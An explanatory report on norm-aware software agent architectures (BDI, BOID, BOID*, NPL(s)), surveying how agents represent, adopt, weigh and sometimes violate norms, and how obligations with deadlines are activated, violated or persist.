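# Norm-aware agent architectures: how artificial agents reason about obeying and breaking norms

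## What is a norm-aware agent, and why let it break rules?

A norm-aware agent is a software agent that stores the rules of its surroundings as explicit data and consults them when it chooses goals and plans. A software agent is a program that pursues goals over time without step-by-step direction from a person. A multi-agent system is an environment that several such programs share, often with people. The first designs for norm-aware agents date from the late 1990s and combine agent programming with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Ordinary software also follows rules, but it can't represent that a rule applies and then break it for a reason.

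In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to get to work. It can take the train, but passengers must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. An agent that doesn't know this rule rides without a ticket and doesn't recognize that it has done anything wrong. A norm-aware agent can plan to buy a ticket, travel without one after weighing the likely fine, or take the car because the cost of a ticket or a possible fine makes the train less attractive.

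### The BDI model

Many of these designs build on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, whose three concepts come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the world, which may be wrong or out of date. Desires are the objectives it could pursue, which may be incompatible. Intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. All three are data structures, and their names describe what each one does in the program.

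The need for intentions is the least obvious of the three. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains it using air traffic management. The software must estimate arrival times, put the aircraft in order and direct the pilots, and the wind can shift while it is still calculating. If it recalculates the best sequence after every change, it loses time and its answer may be out of date by the time it is ready. If it carries out its first answer regardless, the planes may miss their slots. A stored intention lets the agent keep to its plan and reconsider only when a significant change occurs. The designer decides how firmly the agent holds to its commitments. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any new belief or desire that would upset them, a "single-minded" agent lets new beliefs change them, and an "open-minded" agent lets new desires change them as well.

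A BDI agent usually chooses its plans from a library that programmers wrote beforehand. Each plan has a trigger (the event or goal it responds to), a context condition (when it is usable) and a body (the steps). The agent uses these plans in a repeating cycle. On a weekday morning, the commuter agent perceives that it is eight o'clock and that the car is not there, and it updates its beliefs. The hour triggers the goal of being at work. Four plans in the library serve that goal: walking, driving, a ride-sharing service and the train. Walking requires a short distance and driving requires a car, so both context conditions fail. The agent selects the train from the remaining two, and this plan becomes an intention. It carries out the first step, going to the station, and the cycle starts over with new perceptions. If the train line closes in the meantime, the agent drops the intention and turns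 to ride-sharing.

### The vocabulary of norms

That cycle doesn't include rules. To add them, the designer needs a format for writing them down, and Winikoff and colleagues use one from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. It has five parts: who the norm applies to (a passenger), its force (must, must not or may), its aim (have a valid ticket), its condition (when riding public transport) and an "or else" (pay a fine).

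| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | An explicit rule saying what an agent must, must not or may do in given conditions | The ticket rule as a whole |
| Obligation | What an agent must do or bring about | A passenger must have a valid ticket |
| Prohibition | What an agent must not do or bring about | A passenger must not make phone calls on board |
| Permission | What an agent may do or bring about | A child under five may ride without a ticket |
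| Sanction | A consequence, usually a penalty, attached to violating a norm | The fine |
| Regimentation | Making violation impossible, as opposed to allowing it and responding afterwards | A barrier that nobody can pass without a ticket |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | An obligation that comes into force because another norm has been violated | A passenger caught without a ticket must pay the fine |

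In the phrase "do or bring about", bans on what an agent may bring about are harder to implement. An agent can obey a ban on an action by not taking it, but to obey a ban on a state of affairs, it has to foresee which of its actions would lead there. Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms do not provide this kind of look-ahead. Their workaround replaces "do not be on the train without a ticket" with "do not board without a ticket". They concede that the two are not equivalent in theory, although the substitution often works.

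Contrary-to-duty obligations matter because they tell an agent how to behave once a norm has been violated. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, describe a similar case. Al is obliged to do a task for Bob, and a second norm requires Al to tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. This second duty begins when Al decides not to do the task, before any failure, so the agent must be able to inspect its own intentions. The second norm can also determine whether Al does the task. If the task is trivial but silence would ruin his reputation, Al has to consider the duty to tell Bob when deciding whether to skip the task.

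Authors use the word "norm" differently. Dignum and colleagues reserve "obligation" for rules with a specified punishment and "norm" for standards that people keep because the group benefits. In their sense, starting work at nine by custom is a norm, but it would be an obligation if the office docked latecomers' pay. In this report, "norm" covers both.

### Why write norms down, and why let agents violate them?

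Stating norms separately from a program is useful when behaviour can depart from the ideal. If it never did, a programmer could object that separate norms are unnecessary, because the specification already describes the ideal behaviour and the code carries it out. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) cites a 1993 complaint by the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen when such behaviour occurs anyway.

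The complaint has limited force for a closed program under a single designer. It has more force when agents are autonomous and come from different makers, since no one designer can then guarantee what they will all do. Dignum (1999) addressed this kind of setting in *Autonomous agents with norms*. He sorted norms into private, contract and convention levels, and outlined a BDI-based agent architecture that took them into account.

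Dignum and colleagues give two reasons for not hard-coding norms. First, a norm may become obsolete or need amendment as circumstances change while the system is running. Second, agents meet others from systems with different norms, and an agent can only adjust to a difference it can represent.

These reasons support explicit norms, but they don't yet show that agents should be able to violate them. An explicit norm could still serve as a filter that removes every forbidden option before the agent deliberates. Dignum and colleagues reject the filter because an agent behind it obeys whenever it can and never decides whether to. But an agent sometimes has to choose between requirements, as in their example of an academic who is expected at the weekly seminar and is also obliged to make a telephone call at the same hour. The academic can't do both, and a filter that enforced both would leave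 the agent with no options.

The other standard argument for letting agents break norms comes from emergencies. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger needs urgent medical care. Their second example is a robot guide dog whose owner orders it forward on a green light, but which detects a car running the red and moves the other way. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* describes this problem as a central tension in responsible autonomy, because an agent must respect the norms that apply to it but also deviate from them when blind compliance would lead to worse outcomes.

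Instead of letting the agent break a rule, a designer could write the exceptions into it, so that the speed limit does not apply to medical emergencies and guide dogs need not obey dangerous commands. Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can list the exceptions in advance. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. That seems right for roads and pavements, but much less clearly so for an online auction, where the software defines every possible move.

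Violations can also show that a rule works badly. Slavkovik and colleagues imagine a social media platform whose ban on explicit images also covers videos on how to check oneself for breast cancer. Activists openly post explicit images and accept being banned, hoping to get the rule changed. If the platform's software made such posts impossible, its operators would lose this evidence.

### The case for regimentation

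The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot introduced the distinction between regimentation and regulation into this field. Regimentation prevents violations, while regulation leaves agents able to violate a norm and relies on sanctions, rewards or the agents' own choices to keep violations rare. Bench-Capon observes in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that agent-based techniques often rely heavily on software to enforce regimentation.

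A regimented norm holds every time, so other agents can rely on it. Nobody has to detect violations or collect fines, and the agents don't need to reason about the norm. Regulation requires all of this, and it fails when agents expect to escape punishment. An agent that can violate norms for good reasons can also do so for bad ones. Slavkovik and colleagues describe, alongside their emergency taxi, another that speeds down an empty road merely to arrive sooner, and both cars need the same ability to break the speed limit.

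Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, object to regimentation because it curtails agents' autonomy and because the central authority that usually imposes it becomes impractical in large, distributed systems. They also show that regimentation can be built into the agent as well as the environment. Some architectures represent norms explicitly but remove every action or desire that would violate one, so the agent knows the norms but cannot choose to break them.

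In practice, a regulated system usually depends on a regimented one at some point. If a passenger refuses to pay the fine, another norm has to deal with the refusal, and Winikoff and colleagues note that this sequence ends only when someone can force the punishment on the violator. Regimentation is the better choice where designers can list the cases and a single violation would be ruinous, as with a payment ledger that must never spend the same money twice. Violable norms are better where the cases are open-ended and some violations would do good, provided that the agent's way of deciding is trustworthy.

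### The deliberative normative agent

*Deliberate Normative Agents* (Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) is the founding paper of the field. It assumes that norms are useful in societies of agents and adds that "intelligent" violation can be useful too. The agents it proposes represent norms explicitly and use them to deliberate about how to act. They can receive a norm from others, adopt it, and then follow or violate it on purpose.

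The architecture treats these as separate stages. A norm first reaches the agent through communication, only as information about the society. If the agent adopts the norm, the norm becomes a meta-goal (a goal about the agent's own reasoning) and can affect that reasoning in four places. On the train, the ticket rule might generate a new goal (hold a ticket), influence the choice between goals (hold a ticket or catch the 8:05), shape the making of a plan (leave time for the ticket machine) and affect the choice between plans (drive instead). Because the stages are separate, an agent can know a norm without adopting it, or adopt a norm and still violate it, neither of which a filter allows.

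Castelfranchi and colleagues identified the decisions such an agent has to make but didn't supply a procedure for making them. Later work gradually filled in parts of that procedure. *The BOID Architecture*, by Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, placed obligations beside beliefs, intentions and desires and settled conflicts among the four according to the type of agent. Dignum and colleagues connected norms to the BDI cycle through "deontic events". When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the agent posts an event to its own queue, which triggers plans in its library like any other event. In an obedient agent the matching plan fulfills the obligation, while an unscrupulous agent might have a plan for evading it, such as leaving the country.

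In Winikoff and colleagues' example, the agent decides by comparing costs. The ticket is set at 1 and the anticipated fine at 1.5, which already allows for the chance of not being caught. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good. With a factor of 0.5, the adjusted price is 0.5 and the agent buys the ticket. With a factor of 2, the adjusted price is 2 and the agent rides without one. If driving costs less than both the adjusted ticket and the fine, an agent that also values sustainability, and would otherwise have taken the train, drives. Winikoff and colleagues chose these numbers to cover each case, so the example shows that the mechanism can produce all three behaviours. Whether the resulting choices are good depends on the values the designer puts in.

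Six tasks recur across the designs, although few systems perform all of them and some merge two into one:

1. Recognise the norm. The agent finds out that the norm exists, from its designer, from a message or from the conduct of others. Winikoff and colleagues skip this task, because their designer builds the norms in.
2. Adopt it. The agent decides whether to let the norm guide its own goals, for reasons that may range from fear of sanctions to agreement with the norm's purpose.
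3. Instantiate it. The agent works out that a general rule about passengers now binds this passenger, on this train, this morning.
4. Resolve conflicts. The agent checks the norm against its other norms and its existing intentions, and settles which takes precedence if it cannot satisfy them all.
5. Decide on compliance. The agent compares what obedience and violation would each bring, including any sanction.
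6. Act. The agent adds, drops or reorders goals and plan steps to fit its decision and carries them out. If it has chosen to violate the norm, it must then deal with whatever new obligation the violation brings into force.

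## How does the BOID architecture choose between obligations and desires?

BOID chooses by applying one kind of rule before the other. A "social" agent applies its obligations first, so any desire that contradicts them has no effect, while a "selfish" agent does the reverse. Broersen and colleagues designed the architecture in 2001 for agents that face more demands than they can meet. The main problem for such an agent is deciding which desires and obligations to pursue, rather than how to achieve them.

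The four components contain beliefs, obligations, prior intentions and desires, all as conditional rules. "If I go to the conference, I must not spend too much" is an obligation rule, and "if it rains, the streets get wet" is a belief rule. Prior intentions are commitments from earlier decisions. Every rule is defeasible, so its conclusion holds unless the agent has already reached the opposite one.

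### The calculation

The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override. It applies rules one at a time to these observations to build an extension, a consistent set of conclusions about what is true and what it will try to bring about.

In symbols, W is the set of observations, and a ↪ w is a rule with condition a and conclusion w. A function ρ (rho) gives every rule its own number. A rule a ↪ w is applicable to a set of conclusions E if a is in E and neither w nor its negation, ¬w, is in E. The extension E comes from this sequence:

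E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ ∪ {w}), where a ↪ w has the lowest ρ of all the rules applicable to Eᵢ

E = E₀ ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …

Th adds everything that follows logically from the set. When no rule is applicable, the set stops growing and the calculation is over.

The agent looks for rules whose conditions it has already established and whose conclusions are new and consistent with what it has already concluded. It applies the one with the lowest number, adds the conclusion, and repeats the search. Belief rules normally have the lowest numbers, so after adding an obligation, intention or desire, the agent uses its belief rules to work out the consequences before it adds another. Broersen and colleagues call this a feedback loop. The loop also lets one obligation lead to another. For example, an obligation to go and help the neighbours can produce an obligation to tell them that help is coming.

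The 2001 definition does not require w to be new. Taken literally, the procedure stops after one rule, because a rule that has fired stays applicable and its low number keeps every later rule from firing. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) added this requirement.

Once the extension is complete, a planning component turns it into actions. The agent carries them out, updates its four components and observes the world again.

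### Fifteen conflicts and six agent types

A conflict can involve any combination of the four components, which makes fifteen types. Four are internal to one component, six involve a pair, four involve three components and one involves all four. Broersen and colleagues give an example of each:

- Obligation against obligation: the agent must be honest and must be polite, but the honest answer is impolite.
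- Obligation against intention: the agent must see its mother-in-law this weekend but already plans to go to a conference.
- Belief, obligation and intention: the agent must smoke only in smoking areas and intends to smoke, but knows that this is a non-smoking area.

An agent type is an order of priority among the four components. Formally, ρ must keep each component's rules together, so that all the obligations, for instance, have either lower numbers than all the desires or higher ones. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that put beliefs first.

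Beliefs come first to prevent wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off and that it can't have a vacation without time off. If its beliefs are applied first, it concludes that there will be no vacation, which blocks the desire. If the desire is applied first, the agent adopts the vacation as a goal even though it believes it can't get time off.

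This argument comes from the logician Richmond Thomason. BOID extends his logic of belief and desire with obligations and intentions. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason 2010), a later version of work he first presented in 2000, treats both beliefs and desires as default rules, which yield conclusions unless something contradicts them. A hiker thinks that it will rain and that rain will make her wet, but she would rather stay dry. Her desire contradicts her belief that rain will make her wet. Thomason gives priority to the belief because wanting something doesn't make it true. Only feasible actions can fulfil a desire, and in his account beliefs, not desires, determine what is feasible.

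The six remaining orders are all "realistic", which means beliefs override everything else. In a "simple-minded" or stable agent, prior intentions also override obligations and desires. Social agents put obligations above desires, and selfish agents do the reverse.

| Order of priority | Simple-minded? | Social or selfish? |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Yes | Social |
| BIDO | Yes | Selfish |
| BOID | No | Social |
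| BODI | No | Social |
| BDIO | No | Selfish |
| BDOI | No | Selfish |

Even a social agent can violate an obligation. If a BIOD agent already intends to go to the conference, it will not fulfill its obligation to visit its mother-in-law, because it applies intentions before obligations and the two conflict.

Agent types do not resolve conflicts between rules in the same component. If an obligation to be honest conflicts with an obligation to be polite, the designer has to give each one its own priority number. In one version of the prototype, which Broersen and colleagues wrote in the logic-programming language Prolog, the agent tries the rules in the order they appear in the program.

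### An obligation against a desire

Another of the fifteen examples concerns an agent that wants to smoke in its office, which is a non-smoking area. Three rules are enough to represent it:

- Belief: true ↪ non-smoking area
- Obligation: non-smoking area ↪ ¬smoke
- Desire: true ↪ smoke

A rule with the condition "true" needs no prior conclusion. There are no observations, so both agents start with an empty set. They apply the belief rule first and obtain {non-smoking area}.

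The social agent applies its obligation rule next. The rule's condition is in the set, so the rule fires and the set becomes {non-smoking area, ¬smoke}. The desire rule would add "smoke", which contradicts the set, so it can't fire and the agent doesn't smoke.

The selfish agent applies its desires before its obligations and obtains {non-smoking area, smoke}. The obligation would now contradict this set, so it has no effect and the agent smokes. The final set does not record the violation. BOID also attaches no sanction to it, so the agent never weighs a fine against smoking.

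### The conference trip

Broersen and colleagues also work through a conflict among all four components. An agent intends to go to a conference and must not spend too much on it. Its budget covers either a cheap flight and a better hotel or an expensive flight and a cheap hotel. The agent would like the better hotel, but the secretary has already booked an expensive flight. One would expect a social agent to take the cheap hotel and a selfish agent to take the better one and overspend.

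The prototype represents the trip with six rules:

| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief 1 | true ↪ expensive ticket |
| Belief 2 | ¬too much money ↪ cheap hotel and ¬expensive ticket |
| Belief 3 | ¬too much money ↪ ¬cheap hotel and expensive ticket |
| Intention | true ↪ conference |
| Obligation | conference ↪ ¬too much money |
| Desire | true ↪ ¬cheap hotel |

A social agent of type BIOD first derives the expensive ticket, then the conference, then the obligation not to spend too much. When it returns to its beliefs, only belief 3 can fire, because belief 2 contradicts the expensive ticket. Belief 3 adds "¬cheap hotel", and the desire adds nothing further.

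A selfish agent of type BIDO derives the ticket and the conference, and then "¬cheap hotel" from its desire. Nothing in the set contradicts the obligation, so the obligation rule fires too. Because these rules don't conflict, both agents derive the same set, {expensive ticket, conference, ¬too much money, ¬cheap hotel}.

In the published results, however, the social agent stays in a cheap hotel, and the budget is missing from the selfish agent's set. Neither result follows from the rules as printed.

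One cause is apparently an error in beliefs 2 and 3, which pair each flight with the wrong hotel. Swapping the two hotels puts the social agent in the cheap one, but the selfish agent still goes wrong. It has an expensive flight and a better hotel, but no rule from which to conclude that the two together cost too much. The obligation therefore fires, and the agent wrongly concludes that it is within budget. The corrected belief 3 doesn't prevent this, because it leads from the budget to the cheap hotel and a default rule can't be applied in reverse. Adding the belief rule "expensive ticket and ¬cheap hotel ↪ too much money" solves the problem, because the selfish agent then concludes that it is overspending before it reaches the obligation, which can no longer fire.

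A designer therefore has to write a constraint in each direction the agent may need. Dastani and van der Torre do this in their version of the example, a trip to Washington where cheap rooms are never close to the conference site. The agent uses one belief rule to conclude that a cheap room is far away, and another to conclude that a close room is expensive. The social agent takes a cheap room far from the site, and the selfish agent takes an expensive room nearby.

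### When one extension is not enough

Every rule so far has had its own number, so each agent has reached exactly one extension. If two applicable rules share a number, the calculation branches, and each branch produces its own extension. This happens when a designer only partly specifies the agent type. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) includes such partial orders, in which an agent may have no general preference between desires and obligations.

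In some conflicts, the agent needs several extensions because it can't judge an option without seeing its consequences. In the standard example, Al must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. In the fuller version from Dignum and colleagues, Bob is Al's boss, and Al can't do both Bob's task and the one he owes a co-worker, Chris.

Many conflict-resolution methods define a conflict as the smallest set of items that clash, which here contains only the two tasks. If Al considered only those tasks, he might choose Chris's and discover only afterwards that he had to tell Bob and could not reach him. Dignum and colleagues point out that Al would then have to live with the consequences or try to undo his commitment.

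BOID avoids this by completing every extension before it selects one. If the two tasks have equal priority, Al obtains two extensions:

- He does Bob's task and not Chris's.
- He does Chris's task and not Bob's, and he tells Bob.

The duty to tell Bob appears in the second extension, so Al can take it into account before he commits himself.

Dignum and colleagues handle the case differently. Their agent adds to its list of events the duties that might arise, before it deliberates. In their full version, Al must warn whichever colleague he lets down. He has eight options, from doing Bob's task and telling Chris to doing nothing and telling nobody. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris, because obligations to a boss outrank those to a co-worker. But suppose Chris is under severe stress and the organisation has a norm against overburdening such colleagues. If nothing ranks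 this norm against the duty to Bob, Al has to follow his own preferences.

### Selecting an extension

In BOID, a separate component ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner can't find a feasible plan for it, the component sends the next best. The extension that the agent finally selects supplies its prior intentions for the next round. Broersen and colleagues suggest six ways of choosing:

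1. Choose at random.
2. Select the beliefs first and then the desires.
3. Choose the desires that minimise conflicts between beliefs.
4. Prefer maximal or minimal extensions.
5. Prefer extensions with more beliefs, or more desires, and so on.
6. Prefer extensions that overlap most with the others.

They admit that all of these have drawbacks and leave the problem to further research. They add that an agent has to choose something, even if its method for choosing is poor.

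Al's case shows that counting fulfilled obligations can be a crude way to choose an extension. If he preferred the extension that fulfils the most obligations, he would let Bob down, because that extension fulfils two, doing Chris's task and giving the warning, while the other fulfils only one. But he has to give the warning only because he has failed Bob.

Broersen and colleagues also mention attaching gains and losses to the rules. Thomason agrees that numerical utilities suit choices between desires, and he keeps such choices outside the logic. In one of his examples, a hiker can walk home for dry clothes, which adds two hours, or stay wet and avoid the walk. The logic yields an extension for each option, and the hiker picks the one she minds less.

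Thomason rejects preferring extensions with more desires when the extensions differ in their beliefs, because the more attractive plan may rest on a false assumption. If an agent has reasons to believe both that a porch light is on and that it is off, it should not choose the belief that would satisfy more of its desires. Broersen and colleagues suggest a better remedy for such cases, which is to have the agent check which belief is true.

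### Objections to the priority order

Even with a good way of selecting extensions, BOID depends on a static order of priority, ρ, which the designer sets once, before the agent starts observing and acting. A year earlier, Dignum and colleagues had criticised fixed social attitudes in agents that maximise utility. An agent with a fixed attitude can't turn from altruistic to selfish after another agent cheats it, and it can't treat some agents better than others. The same criticism applies to BOID. A designer can put exceptions into the conditions of individual rules, but a social agent will still rank obligations above desires in every situation.

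BOID also ranks whole classes of attitude against each other. A selfish agent gives every desire priority over every obligation, so even a passing desire for a nap outranks a duty to save someone's life. Governatori et al. (2016) credit BOID with building the priority of beliefs over intentions into its structure, but object that mental attitudes and obligations serve only to define which kinds of agent are possible.

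Dastani and van der Torre accept that an agent may prefer some obligations to some desires, but other desires to other obligations. They propose dividing the components, for example by splitting obligations into serious and minor ones and ranking desires between them. This works, but it weakens their argument for agent types. They argue that designers need a general description of behaviour because they can't specify what the agent should do in every unknown situation, yet each subdivision brings the agent type closer to a ranking of individual rules. Dastani, Governatori and colleagues (2005) instead added graded preferences to defeasible logic, a family of formalisms with similar agent types.

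A finer ranking still doesn't explain itself. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, illustrate this objection with an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the original BOID, the agent would have two obligation rules:

- promise ↪ meet
- drowning child ↪ help

The agent can't do both. If the designer gives the second rule priority, the agent helps the child, which is the right result. But the rules include only the facts that there was a promise and that a child is drowning, so the agent has no representation of the designer's reason for putting helping first.

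### Reasoning backwards from purposes

The revised architecture, BOID*, makes the purpose of an action explicit. Its rules for obligations and desires work backwards from an aim to what would achieve it, as in "in order to save a life, help the child" or "in order not to break promises, meet the friend". Reasoning from a result to something that would explain it or bring it about is called abduction.

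BOID* works in two stages. Goal generation runs forwards, as in the original BOID, but uses only observations, beliefs and prior intentions. Deliberation then runs backwards from purposes and revises the intentions.

In the example, the agent already intends to keep its promise, so goal generation first produces the lunch. Deliberation then finds two chains:

- In order to save a life, help the child, which is possible because a child is drowning.
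- In order not to break promises, meet the friend, which applies because there was a promise.

The agent ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so the first chain prevails. The agent then adopts a new intention to help if a child is drowning. Because helping is incompatible with the lunch, the agent reduces the priority of its earlier intention to zero.

The published definitions contain a slip here. Goal generation applies the lowest-numbered rule first, so a zero would promote the old intention, but the accompanying text makes clear that Pandžić and colleagues mean to demote it. Reversing the comparison corrects the error.

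Backward rules also deal with a form of wishful thinking that can occur even when beliefs take priority over desires. In an example from Thomason, an agent wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if it is available. If the designer writes this belief as a forward rule, "have decaf ↪ decaf available", the desire fires, the result feeds back to the beliefs, and the agent concludes that decaf is available. The agent had no evidence about availability, so no belief blocked the desire.

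Thomason solves this by adding planning. His extended logic accepts an extension only if everything in it follows from the agent's beliefs together with the steps of a plan. In BOID*, the agent instead reasons backwards from its desire for decaf to the condition that decaf is available. It forms the intention to have decaf if there is any, and this intention has no effect until the agent learns that there is. If the agent believes there is no decaf, it forms the intention not to have any.

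Separating the two directions also helps with side effects. Someone who wants to go to the dentist and expects it to hurt doesn't want the pain. The original BOID puts the visit and the pain in the same extension and passes both to the planner, while BOID* calculates separate extensions for what the agent wants or ought to achieve.

BOID* only partly answers the objection about reasons. The agent can now trace its decision to help back to the value of saving lives, and one ranking of purposes can govern many particular rules. But the designer still enters the priority of lives over promises as a number, and the agent has no reason for that priority. The designer also still chooses the agent type. The worked examples put beliefs first, obligations and intentions next, and desires last, but BOID* allows other orders, including selfish ones. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the numbers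 with meta-rules, which could make obligations more important than desires in some situations and not in others. So far they have defined the architecture and worked through examples by hand, but they have not reported an implementation.

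## When does a norm start to bind an agent, and when does it end?

A norm starts to bind an agent when the norm's activation condition becomes true for that agent. Designers disagree about whether an obligation should end once the agent has violated it. Some formal systems end the obligation at the deadline and record a failure, while others keep it in force until the agent complies.

### General norms and their instances

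The ticket rule from the train example doesn't bind anyone until they board a train. Boarding creates a norm instance, which is an obligation for that passenger on that train.

*Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, by Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, defines when a norm starts and stops binding an agent in contracts that software can monitor. A general norm has five parts: its type (obligation or permission), an activation condition, a normative condition that shows whether the agent is complying, an expiration condition, and a target (the agents it binds). The parts can contain variables. In the paper's example, a repair company must repair a car within seven days of the start of a contract, provided that the car is at its shop. When a particular car arrives, the system creates an instance of the norm by substituting that car for the variable "Car" throughout.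 A second car would produce a second instance. Each instance stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the activation condition stops holding first.

The general norm also has a life cycle, but a much longer one than its instances, which are single applications of the rule. Thousands of ticket obligations can begin and end in a day while the ticket rule stays the same. In the version of the norm life cycle that Yan and colleagues summarise, designers or agents create a norm, it spreads from agent to agent, enforcement encourages others to adopt it, agents use it in their decisions, and the society forgets it when conditions change. Frantz and Pigozzi compare several such models in a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, edited by Villata (2018). In the oldest, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, campaigners promote a norm until a critical mass accepts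 it, which in international politics is about a third of all states.

### The states of an instance

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) uses the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within 30 days of receiving it or else pay a fine as well. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the obligation no longer applies from day 21. If the customer hasn't paid by day 30, a violation occurs on day 31, and the customer must then pay both the invoice and the fine.

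An obligation of this sort can go through the following changes:

| From | Condition | To |
|---|---|---|
| No instance | The activation condition becomes true (the invoice arrives) | Activated, and now in force |
| In force | The agent achieves the aim by the deadline | Fulfilled |
| In force | The deadline passes before the agent achieves the aim | Violated |
| In force | The reason for the obligation disappears (the seller cancels the order) | Expired |
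| Violated | The norm has a sanction, and the conditions for imposing it hold | Sanctioned |
| Violated or sanctioned | The obligation outlasts its deadline, and the agent achieves the aim late | Fulfilled late |
| Violated or sanctioned | Achieving the aim would no longer serve any purpose | Expired |

A norm can be in more than one of these states at once. On day 31 the customer's obligation is both violated and in force, and it can remain in force after the customer pays the fine.

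### Why obligations need deadlines

The invoice creates an achievement obligation, which the agent fulfils by bringing something about at least once. Such an obligation has little force without a deadline. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) gives the example of a seller who must give a receipt to a buyer who has paid. If the norm sets no deadline, the seller can always promise to provide the receipt later without ever violating the norm.

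One way to write a norm is as a triple (c, φ, ttf). If condition c holds now, the agent must achieve φ before the time to fulfil, ttf, has passed. For example, if ttf is one day and a buyer pays at time t, the seller has until t + 1 to send the receipt. If ttf is zero, the agent must act immediately, such as by unlocking a hotel entrance when a client is standing at it.

A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true throughout a period. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must keep a positive bank balance for 30 days after opening an account. The customer violates this obligation as soon as the balance stops being positive, but can't fulfil it before the 30 days are over. An agent can fulfil an achievement obligation early, but a violation becomes certain only when the deadline passes.

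Prohibitions work like maintenance obligations, because the agent has to keep the forbidden thing from happening. A passenger who has been silent for half the journey has not yet fulfilled the ban on phone calls, since there is still time to make one. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in another chapter of the same collection, define an agent as obeying a prohibition if the deadline arrives before the forbidden state does. An agent can therefore violate a prohibition that has no deadline, but can never finish fulfilling it. They also point out that a monitor can't identify a violation from the current state of the system alone, and has to know the history, including which norms came into force earlier.

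Legal obligations also differ in how soon an agent must fulfil them and whether it can do so before they come into force. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) illustrates these differences with Australian rules. A telecommunications supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by telephone, but has two working days if it comes by email. In neither case can the supplier acknowledge the complaint before receiving it. A rule on moving physical currency, by contrast, requires a report before the movement. Governatori calls an obligation "preemptive" if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. To check compliance with a preemptive obligation, a compliance checker has to search the record from before the obligation comes into force as well as after.

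### Obligations that survive their violation

An unpaid tax shows why a violation need not end an obligation. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, interest on an unpaid balance compounds daily from the due date until the taxpayer pays in full. The IRS also charges a late-payment penalty of 0.5% of the tax owed for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. On a debt of $1,000, the penalty is $5 a month and reaches its $250 limit after 50 months. The taxpayer still owes the tax and the interest after that. If the original obligation ended at the deadline, a taxpayer could settle the debt by paying only the penalty.

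Governatori calls an obligation that persists after its violation "perdurant". Other obligations lose their purpose at the deadline. A baker who hasn't delivered a wedding cake by the wedding has violated the obligation, but delivering it the next day would be useless. In Governatori and colleagues' version of this example, the sanction is that the customer no longer has to pay.

Whether an obligation persists after its deadline depends on its purpose, so no general rule about deadlines can separate the tax from the cake. The designer has to specify for each norm whether its obligations end at the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk list the norms whose obligations end then. All other obligations persist until the agent fulfils them or another norm cancels them.

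The designer must also decide whether a sanction makes up for the violation. In Governatori's definitions, a business process that violates an obligation still counts as compliant if it meets every obligation that compensates for the violation. For a perdurant obligation, the process must meet the original obligation as well as the penalties.

### Alice and Bob in NPL(s)

The Normative Programming Language (NPL) is a notation for norms that a program interprets while the system runs. Its two basic constructs are obligation and regimentation, and it represents a sanction as an obligation. Yan and colleagues extended it to NPL(s), which has separate rules for sanctions.

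An obligation in NPL(s) has the form `obligation(a, m, g, d)`:

- a is the bearer, the agent that has the obligation.
- m is the maintenance condition, which must stay true for the obligation to remain in force.
- g is the aim, a state that the agent must try to bring about.
- d is the deadline.

For an obligation to pay for an order, the maintenance condition m could be that the customer hasn't cancelled the order. Despite its name, this condition doesn't turn the obligation into a maintenance obligation.

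A new obligation is "active". It becomes "inactive" if m becomes false, "fulfilled" if g becomes true before d, and "unfulfilled" if d comes first. The last three states are final. The norm can specify a sanction rule for each, so a designer can reward compliance as well as punish violation.

Yan and colleagues' example has two norms:

| Part | Norm n1 | Norm n2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation condition | `v1(X) & X > 5` | `sanction(A, fine(X)) & extra(C)` |
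| Bearer | `alice` | `bob` |
| Maintenance condition | `true` | `true` |
| Aim | `b(0)` | `apply_fine(A, X*C)` |
| Deadline | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Sanction rule if unfulfilled | `sr1` | `sr2` |

The example begins when the system acquires the fact v1(20). Since 20 is greater than 5, norm n1 activates, and Alice has three seconds to achieve b(0), which stands for any goal. She misses the deadline, so her obligation becomes unfulfilled.

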